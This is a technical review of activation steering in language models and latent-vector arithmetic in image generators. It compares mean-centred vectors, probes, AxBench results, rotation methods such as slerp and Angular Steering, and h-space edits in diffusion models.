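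Unlike "love", "fantasy story" has no obvious opposite whose activation could be subtracted to make a steering vector. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023), Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues subtracted the average activation for general text instead.

Subtracting the general average is necessary because a language model's activations share a large offset from zero, b, whatever the text is about. If f is the direction for fantasy, the average activation over many fantasy stories is roughly f + b, and most of its length may come from b. Jorgensen's group found that in GPT-2-XL the five words closest to the average were the same for fantasy, science fiction and sports: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After they subtracted the general average, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical".

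A vector made this way could turn a story about a boy playing football into one about a fairy in the garden. In a test with six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, answered 45.7% correctly with centred vectors and 29.2% with uncentred ones. Much of the improvement came from naming capitals and translating English words into French, so a vector can encode at least some French.

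Jorgensen and colleagues suggested that subtracting "Hate" from "Love" removes the same offset, which would explain why "Love" alone failed. Image researchers rarely had to remove an offset, because the average latent vector is zero under a standard Gaussian prior. In StyleGAN's inner space, which has no such prior, the StyleSpace researchers also subtracted the average of all faces.

### Choosing where to steer with a classifier

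In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA-7B more truthful by editing individual attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention step. For every head, they trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts from the head's output whether an answer is true. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time. They then steered only the 48 heads with the best probes, and repeated this for each new token.

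The group used the probes to choose which attention heads to steer, and each probe also gave a possible direction to steer in. They compared this direction with one computed as a difference of means, using questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could avoid every falsehood by declining to answer.

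| Direction | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| Probe's weights | 34.8% |
| Difference of means | 42.3% |

This fits the earlier calculation for images, which favoured the difference of means for editing. The same method raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

Prompting worked better than steering in one comparison, where each method could use only 5% of the questions. Steering raised LLaMA's score from 30.5% to 43.5%, while putting worked examples in the prompt raised it to 49.5%. Using both raised it to 51.4%.

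### How the image and text methods correspond

| | Editing faces | Steering text |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers average | Latent vectors of pictures with and without a property | Activations for texts with and without a property, from one pair to hundreds |
| Where they add the vector | To the latent vector at the generator's input | To the activations at one or more middle layers, at some or all tokens |
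| What sets the strength | A coefficient, where 1 is the average gap between the groups | A coefficient found by trial, or a number of standard deviations in *Inference-Time Intervention* |
| How they judge success | Mostly by eye, sometimes with classifiers or human raters | With word counts, classifiers and language models as judges |
| How they check side effects | Changes in other properties of the face | Perplexity on unrelated text and general-knowledge questions |

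Automatic judging makes it possible to count successes over thousands of texts. But *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most researchers rely on classifiers or models like GPT, and that large-scale human evaluations of steered emotion and style are lacking.

Steering a language model differs from editing an image generator's latent vector in three ways. The clearest is that activations have no prior to check an edit against. Turner's group instead searched for settings that worked, usually trying coefficients from 3 to 20 and layers from 6 to 24. In this respect, steering is closer to editing StyleGAN's inner vector, or a classifier's activations as Upchurch did, than to adding the original smile vector.

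Text also has many token positions, whereas DCGAN makes a whole picture from one latent vector. A steering vector's effect depends on which positions it is added to. When Turner's group moved the wedding vector from the start of the prompt to the end, the average number of wedding words per continuation rose from 0.70 to 0.87, but the text was often ungrammatical. The activations at the last position directly determine the next word, so the model has no later tokens in which to recover.

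A face editor usually adds the vector once, while contrastive activation addition and Inference-Time Intervention add it for every token of the answer. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, one mistake can lead to more. Panickssery and colleagues suggested adding the vector at fewer, well-chosen positions to allow stronger steering before the text deteriorates.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

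By 2025 there were many steering methods, mostly tested on different tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them on one benchmark with prompting and fine-tuning (training the model further). (Zhengxuan Wu is not the Wu who studied StyleSpace.) The benchmark used Google's Gemma-2 models with two and nine billion parameters, and sets of 500 concepts such as "Golden Gate Bridge". A steered model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer.

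A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 2 scores 2 overall, and one rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5. If any of the three ratings is zero, the overall score is zero, so an answer that talks about the bridge but ignores the question scores zero. For each concept, the group chose the best of 14 steering strengths and then tested it on different instructions.

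They also tested how well each method could detect a concept. The last column shows how often a text with the concept gets a higher detection score than a text without it.

| Method | Steering score, 0 to 2 | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 92.9% |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that edits activations) | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with a few added weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.543 | 93.8% |
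| Difference of means | 0.239 | 94.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 69.5% |
| Probe's weights | 0.098 | 94.0% |

A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions without labels, much like the one Goh used on faces. The difference of means did better than the autoencoder but much worse than prompting. The probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but the probe's steering score was less than half as high, so good detection is again weak evidence that a vector is useful for editing.

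The difference of means might have scored higher with more closely matched training texts. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the 72 texts with each concept, while Gemma wrote the 72 without it. The texts without the concept also covered a wider mix of prose, code and mathematics. The vector must therefore include some of the difference between the two models' writing, just as White's uncorrected smile vector included some of the difference between women and men.

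Prompting also scored higher on the larger Gemma model, at almost 1.1 compared with about 0.7 on the smaller one. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reran the prompts on the larger model and got 1.079, so the high score is reproducible. The prompts averaged 93 tokens, a small overhead for most uses.

### Better vectors since 2025

Later work has narrowed the gap between steering and prompting, and on some tests closed it. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network to produce the steering vector from a description of the concept and the activations for the current prompt. On the larger Gemma, it scored 1.091 for concepts seen in training, compared with 1.075 for prompting. For concepts not seen in training, it scored 0.934, compared with 1.091 for prompting. A version that saw only the description scored 0.751 on concepts seen in training, so a large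 part of the gain came from tailoring the vector to each prompt. Doing so gives up the simplicity of using a single "wedding" vector for all texts.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a steering method trained to reproduce the changes a prompt makes to the activations. It beat prompting on AxBench with both sizes of Gemma. The answers expressed the concept more strongly, but the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant to the question.

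A fixed vector can also do much better than a difference of means. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) adds a single direction at one layer, as the older methods do, but chooses it differently. Its AxBench scores were 75% to 151% higher than the difference of means. Prompting still scored highest on AxBench, but the new vectors beat it on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models. Much of the weakness in the AxBench table therefore came from how researchers chose the direction, not from adding it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, make a similar case for sparse autoencoders, which came close to LoRA on AxBench when the researchers used labelled data to choose and name the directions.

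Steering's performance also depends on how specific the goal is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared goals at three levels of detail for sentiment, personality and language features. Steering could match or beat prompting at the most general level, but fell further behind as the goals became more specific. This may explain why steering does poorly on the hundreds of narrow concepts in AxBench and better on broad moods. It also fits the first experiments, in which steering could make GPT-2-XL's text more loving but couldn't teach the model a rule about geese.

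Some styles are much easier to steer than others. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested style vectors on a Llama and a Qwen model. Bullet points, a formal tone and rhetorical questions were among the ten most effective styles in both models. Rhymes, screenplays and tweets were among the ten least effective, and steering towards them produced text that either lacked the style or stopped making sense. The most effective styles tended to be ones that language models often use without steering. Jahanian's colour vector had a similar limit, as it worked on sports cars but not on fire engines.

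Prompting is therefore the better default for most purposes, especially for a specific topic, and it works with models whose activations the user can't access. But users can adjust the strength of steering continuously, and they can combine it with prompting. In *Steer Like the LLM*, adding steering to a prompt consistently made models follow instructions more accurately than the prompt alone, although some models became less coherent.

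## Do the faults found in image generators return in language models?

Most steering scores are averages over many prompts, so a vector that helps a little on every prompt can score the same as one that helps a lot on some and backfires on others. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) therefore measured each prompt separately in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used contrastive activation addition, the method Panickssery's group had tried on Llama 2, and found that balancing the examples didn't make the method reliable.

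### Balanced examples, uneven effects

Tan's group tested steering in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 sets of questions. Each set covered one behaviour or opinion, and each question had two answers, labelled A and B. In some sets the answers were "Yes" and "No". The group computed a steering vector from 40% of the questions in a set, then added it at the last token of other questions, using seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5.

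For each question and coefficient, they recorded

score of the answer that shows the behaviour − score of the other answer

where the scores are logits, the numbers that a model converts into probabilities. They then fitted a straight line through the seven results. A positive slope means that the vector works on that question, and a negative slope means that it pushes the model the wrong way. If the slope is 3 on half of the questions and −1 on the rest, the average is 1, which looks like a modest success even though the vector backfires half the time.

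Some real vectors were about that bad, with negative slopes for almost half of the questions in several of the 40 sets. Even vectors that mostly worked varied a lot in strength from one question to the next. Largely the same behaviours were easy to steer in both models, so the problem comes more from the behaviour or its questions than from the model.

One cause was the format of the answers. Tan's group had assigned the letters at random, so that A and B each stood for the target behaviour equally often, and had done the same with "Yes" and "No". The vectors still worked better when the target answer had a particular letter, which was B in a set of questions about accepting correction and A in one about self-awareness. In sets with "Yes" and "No", steering towards "Yes" was generally easier. These biases explained much of the variation between questions in some sets, but left most of it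 unexplained in others.

White's balancing was enough to stop a smile vector from changing a person's sex. It probably worked better there because a smile vector should make the same change to every face, while a sycophancy vector has to favour A on some questions and B on others. A constant push towards A would help on half of the questions and hurt on the rest. Balancing removes the average difference between the letters from the vector, but the later layers still have to turn the vector into the right letter for each question, and they may do that better for one letter than for the other. Part of this problem may disappear in ordinary writing, which has no answer letters.

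Tan's group also tested the vectors after adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Most vectors that had worked on the plain questions still worked, though less well on average, especially in Qwen. They transferred best when the model already behaved similarly with and without the instructions. This is a drawback because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it wouldn't otherwise show.

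### Filtering out an unwanted topic

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* includes an experiment closer to the smile problem, because the researchers deliberately introduced the unwanted correlation. They took ten concepts from AxBench and sorted the training texts into five topics. One version of the training data kept the natural mix of topics, while in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single topic.

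Each vector was the average for the concept minus the average over all concepts. These vectors scored 0.565 on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2 with the natural mix of examples, but only 0.306 with the skewed data. The cosine between the skewed vector and the planted topic direction was 0.849, so most of what the vector added was the topic. The mix of examples therefore matters for text as well as images, although changing it can't fix every fault.

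When the researchers projected out the planted direction, using the same formula as InterFaceGAN, the score rose to 0.583. That remedy requires knowing what to remove. Their own method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, works without topic labels. It looks for directions in which the following quantity is large:

scatter of the target concept − r × average scatter of the other concepts

Scatter is how far the activations spread from a common centre, and r sets how heavily to penalise variation that other concepts share. Suppose the target concept has a scatter of 5 in one direction and 10 in another, while the other concepts average 1 and 12. With r = 1, the directions score 5 − 1 = 4 and 10 − 12 = −2. The method keeps the first direction and drops the second, although the target varies more along the second. It then projects the original vector onto the subspace formed by a few dozen of the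 highest-scoring directions.

On the skewed data, the filtered vectors scored 0.543, which was 88% of their score with the natural mix. Their cosine similarity with the planted topic was only 0.071. On ordinary AxBench data, the filter also raised the score of a plain difference of means by 0.28 to 0.36 points. It needs examples of other concepts to compare with, but five to ten of them provided most of the benefit.

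The researchers had 23 people rate 296 of the AxBench answers without telling them which method had produced each one. Their ratings put the five methods tested in the same order as the automatic judge's, with the filtered vectors first.

### When one direction isn't enough

Contrastive Covariance Steering uses a subspace to clean a vector, but then adds the same cleaned vector to every text, which may be the wrong kind of edit for some behaviours. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) examined 36 of the question sets that Tan's group had used and looked for what the successful ones have in common.

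Two properties of the activations predicted which vectors would be reliable. One was how closely the activation differences between paired answers agreed in direction. The steering vector is the average of these differences, and Braun measured the cosine between each difference and that average. If half of the differences are (1, 0.2) and half are (1, −0.2), the average is (1, 0) and every cosine is 0.98. If they are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is still (1, 0), but every cosine is only 0.32, so the steering vector captures little of the change in any one example.

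The other predictor was how well the vector separates the activations for the two kinds of answer. Braun measured this by comparing the gap between the groups along the vector with the spread within them. The lengths of the individual differences didn't explain the failures.

This is consistent with the finding that a good classifier can be a poor steering vector. That finding came from comparing methods of computing a vector for the same concept, while Braun compared behaviours using a single method. Both measurements need only the training examples, so a user can spot likely failures before generating any steered text.

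Braun also computed vectors from seven types of prompt. For a given behaviour, the vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well. All seven types tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours, so rewriting the prompt is unlikely to fix a bad vector. Braun concluded that the unreliable behaviours have a curved or otherwise complicated representation, which one straight step approximates badly. Reed's rotating shapes had the same problem, because the right step depended on which way the shape already pointed.

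Braun's evidence fits that conclusion but doesn't settle it, because the differences would also point in different directions if the questions were badly written or mixed two separate behaviours. Tan's group had suggested both possibilities for the behaviours it could not steer.

A more flexible approach chooses a direction for each activation. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called COBRAS. It pulls an activation towards nearby examples of the desired behaviour and pushes it away from nearby examples of the undesired one, so two prompts can get different directions. Upchurch's group had similarly computed a new vector for each photograph of a face from its nearest neighbours. COBRAS weights the examples using a Schrödinger bridge, which describes the most probable way for one probability distribution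 to turn into another. Dalili's group mentions earlier use of such bridges to translate images, so it knew of at least some work on image generation, though not necessarily of concept vectors. In tests of helpfulness, truthfulness and toxicity on four models, COBRAS beat earlier steering methods in nearly every case.

### What addition does to length and angle

Straight lines through an image generator's latent space produce vectors that are too short. Adding a steering vector usually has the opposite effect. If an activation has length r, and c is its cosine with a concept vector of length 1, then adding the concept vector with coefficient α gives

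new length = √(r² + 2αrc + α²)

new cosine = (rc + α) / new length

For an activation of length 10 at right angles to the concept, r is 10 and c is 0:

| Coefficient | New length | New cosine | Angle to the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 90° |
| 5 | 11.2 | 0.45 | 63° |
| 10 | 14.1 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 20 | 22.4 | 0.89 | 27° |

The coefficient therefore controls two things at once, and its effect depends on the activation's length. A coefficient of 10 turns the activation in the table by 45°, but it would turn an activation of length 20 by only 27°. Activations tend to get longer in later layers, so a coefficient that works at one layer can be far too weak or too strong at another.

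Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* that steering often needs a coefficient large enough to make the added vector about as long as the activation itself, or longer. If the two are equally long and at right angles, their sum is 41% longer than the original activation. Dalili's group found that activation lengths at the last token of a prompt had a standard deviation of 2.5% to 7.3% of the mean in four models, so these activations lie in a fairly thin shell, as random latent vectors do. An increase of 41% is at least five standard deviations.

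However, activations do not always lie near the shell. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found that activation length at the last prompt token in Gemma-2-9B had a standard deviation of 53%, so an extra 41% in length would be unremarkable there. During text generation, the standard deviation was 21% for Gemma and 11% to 16% for the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models.

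Length may also matter less in a transformer than in an image generator. Current Llama, Qwen and Gemma models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention or feed-forward step, so excess length in a steered vector does not change the input to the next step. The excess length does remain in the stream itself, however, and later updates turn a longer vector less. An update of length 5 at right angles to the vector turns it by 27° if the vector has length 10, but by only 19° if it has length 14.1.

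### Rotating instead of adding

If the layers respond to an activation's direction, one can rotate the activation without changing its length. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) does this within a fixed two-dimensional plane. The method computes a difference of means at many points in the network and chooses the one most similar to the rest as the concept vector. The plane's second axis is the first principal component of all these vectors, with the part along the concept vector removed. The method then rotates the part of each activation that lies in the plane to a chosen angle and leaves the other dimensions unchanged.

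For example, the activation (3, 4, 12) can be rotated in the plane of its first two coordinates, with the concept along the first axis. The part in the plane, (3, 4), has length 5. Rotating it onto the concept gives (5, 0, 12), and rotating it to the second axis gives (0, 5, 12). All three vectors have length 13. Vu and Nguyen point out that ordinary addition followed by rescaling is also a rotation. However, its plane contains the activation itself, and it can never turn the activation by a full 180°.

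Rotating only within a fixed plane limits how much the edit changes the activation. In the example, most of the activation lies outside the plane, so even the strongest rotation leaves a cosine of only 5/13, or 0.38, with the concept. Vu and Nguyen tested the general ability of six models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on small benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic at 10° intervals around the circle. Accuracy remained mostly stable, except in Qwen2.5-3B, which did worse on every benchmark between 160° and 280°.

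Both 3-billion-parameter models also wrote incoherent text at many angles when the method rotated every activation. A variant that rotates only activations already pointing towards the concept kept the text much closer to normal. Vu and Nguyen suggested that small models pack several features into the same plane, which would be another case of entanglement.

Part of this safety may come from weak steering. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* compared how well the methods made models express an emotion, counting only settings at which the text stayed fluent and on topic. Gemma-2-9B scored 23 out of 100 without steering, 27 with Angular Steering and 79 with a plain difference of means. The corresponding scores for Qwen3-8B were 20, 22 and 62. However, Angular Steering strongly changed the behaviour in Vu and Nguyen's main test, so its strength evidently depends on the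 concept.

Spherical Steering, which You and colleagues introduced in 2026, isn't confined to a fixed plane. As *Steering Geometry* (2026) describes it, the method normalises the difference of means and treats it and its opposite as two poles on a sphere. It rotates an activation towards the desired pole when the activation leans far enough towards the opposite one, then restores its original length. In the version that Aparin and Gaintseva tested, the user sets the final cosine γ:

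new activation = r (γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

Here s is the concept vector and v is the direction of the rest of the activation, both with length 1. This is slerp from the activation towards the concept, stopped partway. With r = 10 and γ = 0.7, it gives 7 units of the concept and 7.1 of everything else. Addition can reach the same angle with 9.8 units of the concept and the original 10 of everything else, but this increases the activation's length to 14.

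*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calls the operation slerp and cites Shoemake and White for it. This is a documented link from White's paper on image generators to activation steering. Vu and Nguyen cite no work on image generators. They base their argument for rotation on how transformers normalise activations, and they build on an earlier length-preserving method for language models, so they probably arrived at the remedy independently. Aparin and Gaintseva cite no work on image generators either.

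Nguyen's group also showed when slerp is the right choice. They define collateral damage as the average squared change along all the features that one didn't mean to edit:

damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

with h for the old activation, x for the new one and Σ for a matrix that makes changes in some directions cost more than in others. If features point evenly in all directions, every change of a given size costs the same, and slerp does the least damage for a chosen cosine and length. In real models features cluster, so a slightly longer route can disturb fewer of them. The group's method, COAST, searches for that route and estimates Σ from the model's activations on ordinary text. On Qwen2.5-14B, more damage by this measure went with lower accuracy on each of six benchmarks, with correlations stronger than −0.9.

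### Separating angle from length

Aparin and Gaintseva asked whether keeping activations' length fixed is a good idea. They used seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets about truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. First, they trained linear classifiers to recognise each concept from the full activation, from its direction alone and from its length alone. Removing the length changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every case. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, classifiers recognised positive film reviews with 92.5% accuracy from full activations and 92.4% from direction alone. Classifiers using length alone were 45% to 58% accurate across all models and datasets, which is close to guessing.

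That supports the idea behind rotation. But a property that doesn't help recognise a concept can still affect how well the model works. To check, they rotated activations to a chosen cosine and then multiplied their length by a factor β. The table shows the model's perplexity on encyclopedia text as a multiple of its normal value, and the change in the target behaviour in percentage points.

| Target cosine | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Behaviour, original length | Behaviour, 20% longer |
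|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a cosine of 0.7, the longer vectors lowered perplexity in every run and almost halved the average. Strictly preserving length is therefore harmful when steering is strong. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that it suppresses other information, since at this cosine everything other than the concept shrinks to about 71% of its former size. This explanation is incomplete, because the next step rescales its input and so removes the difference in length. Length can matter only once later updates are added to the stream, because they change the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one.

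The improvement matters little in practice at that strength, because a perplexity 84 times the normal value means the model is broken either way. Most of the change in behaviour had already appeared at a cosine of 0.3. If an activation of length 10 starts at a right angle to the concept vector, adding the vector with a coefficient of about 3 reaches that cosine and makes the activation only 5% longer, so it makes little difference in this range whether one adds or rotates. Length becomes a problem mainly for concepts that need much stronger steering, like those for which Luo's group used vectors as long as the activation.

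Aparin and Gaintseva also added a vector with one fixed coefficient and then rescaled the result to the activation's original length. This made little difference to the behaviour or the perplexity. Correcting the length had fixed the pictures in image generators, so the same symptom in language models seems to come mainly from turning the activation too far, not from changing its length.

They also tested whether the arc is a good path. They kept the activation's length and its cosine with the concept vector fixed, but turned the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians (about 11°) away from the point that slerp gives. Perplexity rose by 22% to 23%. Preserving the direction of the rest of the activation, as slerp does, therefore appears to help, although slerp's fixed length is not an advantage.

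### Keeping activations in their normal range

Bodin's group had shown that a latent vector can have the right length and still be nothing like a normal one. The same applies to activations, and Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, note that rotation doesn't guarantee a normal result. Since activations have no prior, their method estimates the normal range from examples, in four steps:

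1. Collect activations from prompts on which the model already shows the desired behaviour, and from prompts on which it doesn't.
2. Use PCA to keep the directions that explain 40% of the variance.
3. Measure how far each activation lies from the centre of the desired group, counting distance in standard deviations, and find the distance within which 95% of the group falls.
4. For each new token, choose the largest coefficient that keeps the steered activation within that distance.

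In one dimension, suppose the desired group has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, so 95% of it lies between about 3 and 7. An activation at 1 gets a coefficient of 6, and one at 4 gets a coefficient of 3. If no coefficient brings the activation inside the range, the method uses the one that brings it closest.

Vogels and colleagues compared this with two fixed coefficients and with MERA, an earlier method that adds just enough of the vector to bring an activation up to a set threshold. The scores below, for two of Panickssery's behaviours, are averages over six models writing free text. A score of 1 would mean steering corrected every answer that had lacked the desired behaviour.

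| Method | Small reward now: score | Perplexity | Making things up: score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.52 | 3.9 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
| MERA | 0.49 | 3.7 | 0.27 | 4.8 |
| Fixed coefficient of 1.5 | 0.09 | 3.6 | 0.06 | 4.2 |
| Fixed coefficient of 1 | 0.05 | 3.6 | 0.06 | 4.2 |

Adapting the coefficient steered far more strongly and raised perplexity only slightly. But the fixed coefficients may have been too low. On the reward questions in Gemma-2-2B, In-Distribution Steering applied about four times as much steering as a coefficient of 1, averaged over layers and tokens, and the group tried no fixed value above 1.5. In-Distribution Steering also did about as well on these two behaviours as MERA, which doesn't model the distribution. On a third behaviour, MERA often produced nonsense while In-Distribution Steering stayed readable, which is better evidence for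 setting a limit.

The limit could miss an activation that is abnormal in the directions PCA discards, which hold 60% of the variance. Keeping more directions made steering worse, because distances in many dimensions are hard to estimate from few examples.

COBRAS checks the prompt instead of the steered activation. Dalili's group found that several strong steering methods made models more truthful but noticeably worse at general knowledge and school mathematics. COBRAS therefore compares each prompt with the examples used to derive the steering, and steers weakly or not at all when the prompt looks unfamiliar. Steering should then have little effect on how the model answers an arithmetic question.

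Luo's group, which included Alec Radford, first author on the DCGAN paper, went further and trained a generative model of activations. It is a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise in small steps. The group trained it on one billion activations from a Llama model processing web pages. After steering, the method mixes the activation half and half with random noise, then uses the diffusion model to clean up the result in 20 steps. The group presents this as a version of SDEdit, which repairs crude edits to pictures in the same way.

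The repaired activations gave more fluent text for the same strength of steering, both with 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder and with three personality traits. Larger diffusion models, trained with more computation, repaired the activations better. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, though, repairing a token's activation takes more computation than producing the token, because the diffusion model has 3.4 billion parameters and runs 20 times per token. The diffusion model also handles each token separately, so it can't detect when a normal-looking activation doesn't fit the rest of the sentence.

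## Does the arithmetic work in current image generators, and can one vector steer both pictures and text?

By 2023, diffusion models generated better pictures than GANs. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, so it has no short latent vector, like DCGAN's 100 numbers, that determines the whole picture. Researchers who wanted to add a smile by arithmetic had to find a different place to add the vector.

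### From noise to a picture

To train a diffusion model, researchers mix photographs with varying amounts of Gaussian noise. With x₀ for the photograph and n for the noise, the mixture at step t is

x_t = √α_t x₀ + √(1 − α_t) n

where α_t is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is almost nothing else. A network receives the mixture and learns to predict the noise. Removing the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean photograph:

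estimate = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) × predicted noise) / √α_t

To generate a picture, the model starts with pure noise and works backwards. Each step mixes the estimate with some of the predicted noise, in the proportions for the next lower noise level:

x_(t−1) = √α_(t−1) × estimate + √(1 − α_(t−1)) × predicted noise

Suppose a pixel of the photograph has the value 0.5, the noise there is 1, and α_t is 0.64. The mixture is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the network predicts the noise correctly, the estimate of the original pixel is (1.0 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. If α is 0.81 at the next step, the new value is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 1 = 0.89, which is a little closer to the photograph's 0.5.

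The starting noise is the nearest thing to a latent vector. In DDIM, the version described above, it determines the picture, and Bodin's group found that slerp between two starting noises works well. But the starting noise, like Glow's latent vector, has as many numbers as the picture. Stable Diffusion works on compressed pictures, but even these have tens of thousands of numbers. In DDPM, an older version, the model also adds fresh noise at every step, so the starting noise alone doesn't determine the picture.

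### A smile in the middle of the network

The network that predicts the noise was usually a U-Net, which shrinks the picture to a small grid of activations and then enlarges it again. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, proposed editing the activations at the narrowest point, which they called h-space. In one model of faces, this grid has 8 by 8 cells with 512 numbers each, or 32,768 in all. The network computes new activations at every step, so making a picture in 50 steps produces 1.6 million of these numbers, about eight times as many as the picture itself contains.

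H-space is orderly, even though it is not compact. Adding the same vector had the same effect on different pictures, and a longer vector gave a stronger edit. Adding the vectors for two properties changed both. Kwon's group searched for each vector without changing the model's weights. The search used CLIP, a pair of networks that turn pictures and texts into comparable vectors, to check how well the edited picture matched a description.

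Their method uses the edited activations only to estimate the clean picture, then mixes back the noise that the unedited network predicts. It makes these edits only in the early steps, then lets the model run normally, and adds fresh noise in the last steps, according to *GeoNaviDiff* (2026), which builds on the method.

The step formula shows why it helps to edit only one of the two parts. Raising the predicted noise lowers the estimate but increases the noise that the model mixes back in. In the pixel example, if an edit raises the predicted noise by 0.1, the next value falls by 0.068 when only the estimate uses the edit, but by 0.024, about a third as much, when both parts use it. With smaller steps, the two changes nearly cancel within each step.

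Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, found that editing both parts still works and needs only one run of the network per step instead of two, although the effect is weaker. They credited Radford's group with showing the same kind of arithmetic in GANs, so the link back to DCGAN is documented in this case. In one example, they subtracted the activations for an unsmiling person from those for a smiling one, and added a fraction of the difference to a third person's activations, which produced a smile.

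They then used a classifier to sort generated faces, as in InterFaceGAN, and computed the differences between the groups' means. A smile vector in h-space needed only a few labelled examples. Arithmetic on the starting noise also worked, but it needed more than 200 for a similar result.

H-space, however, holds only part of the information about a picture. When the group swapped the activations of two pictures but kept each picture's noise, features such as gender switched between them while the backgrounds stayed. The U-Net has shortcuts that carry detail around the narrow point, so the picture still depends on the noisy input.

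The group also used PCA, as GANSpace had, and found directions for pose, gender, age and smiling. Random vectors of the same length barely changed the picture, and longer ones quickly spoiled it. PCA worked less well for churches and bedrooms than for faces, which all have their eyes and mouths in about the same place.

The old entanglement was there too. The group removed it with the projection that InterFaceGAN had used, then scored edits of 100 faces with CLIP and repeated the test ten times:

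| Vector | Intended change, before | Intended change, after | Largest side effect, before | Largest side effect, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.31 (gender) | 0.20 (glasses) |
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.68 (age) | 0.36 (hat) |
| Age | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.38 (glasses) |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.58 (age) | 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.13 (smile) |

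The scores for different properties may not be on the same scale, because the group used different kinds of descriptions for them. Comparing the same property before and after projection is safer. Projection sharply reduced most side effects, but it raised the glasses vector's effect on hats from 0.14 to 0.36, and the age vector still added glasses almost as strongly as before.

Researchers still use h-space. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) used it to represent artists' styles and found that pictures by different artists stayed in separate clusters even with noise added. But h-space comes from the narrow middle layer of the U-Net, and newer generators such as Flux use transformers, which have no such layer.

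### Differences between captions and between weights

The arithmetic can also be applied to the description that a generator works from. CLIP is trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's DALL·E 2, described a diffusion model that turns a picture's CLIP vector back into a picture. To edit a picture, one subtracts the vector of a caption such as "a house" from that of "a house in winter", then uses slerp to turn the picture's own vector towards the difference. A difference between captions can edit a picture because CLIP was trained to match pictures with text.

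The same paper blended two pictures by slerp between their CLIP vectors. A CLIP vector leaves many details open, so the result also depends on the starting noise. Applying slerp to the two pictures' noises as well makes the path begin and end at the original pictures. Using a single random noise for the whole path allows endless transitions, since each noise gives a different one, but their ends generally don't match the originals.

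*Concept Sliders* (2023) moved the arithmetic to the model's weights, as task arithmetic had done for other networks. David Bau, who led the work on GAN Dissection, was one of its authors. A slider is a LoRA, a small set of added weights:

new weights = old weights + μ × slider

Here μ is the coefficient. A rank-4 LoRA represents the change to each layer as the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that takes 8,000 numbers instead of a million.

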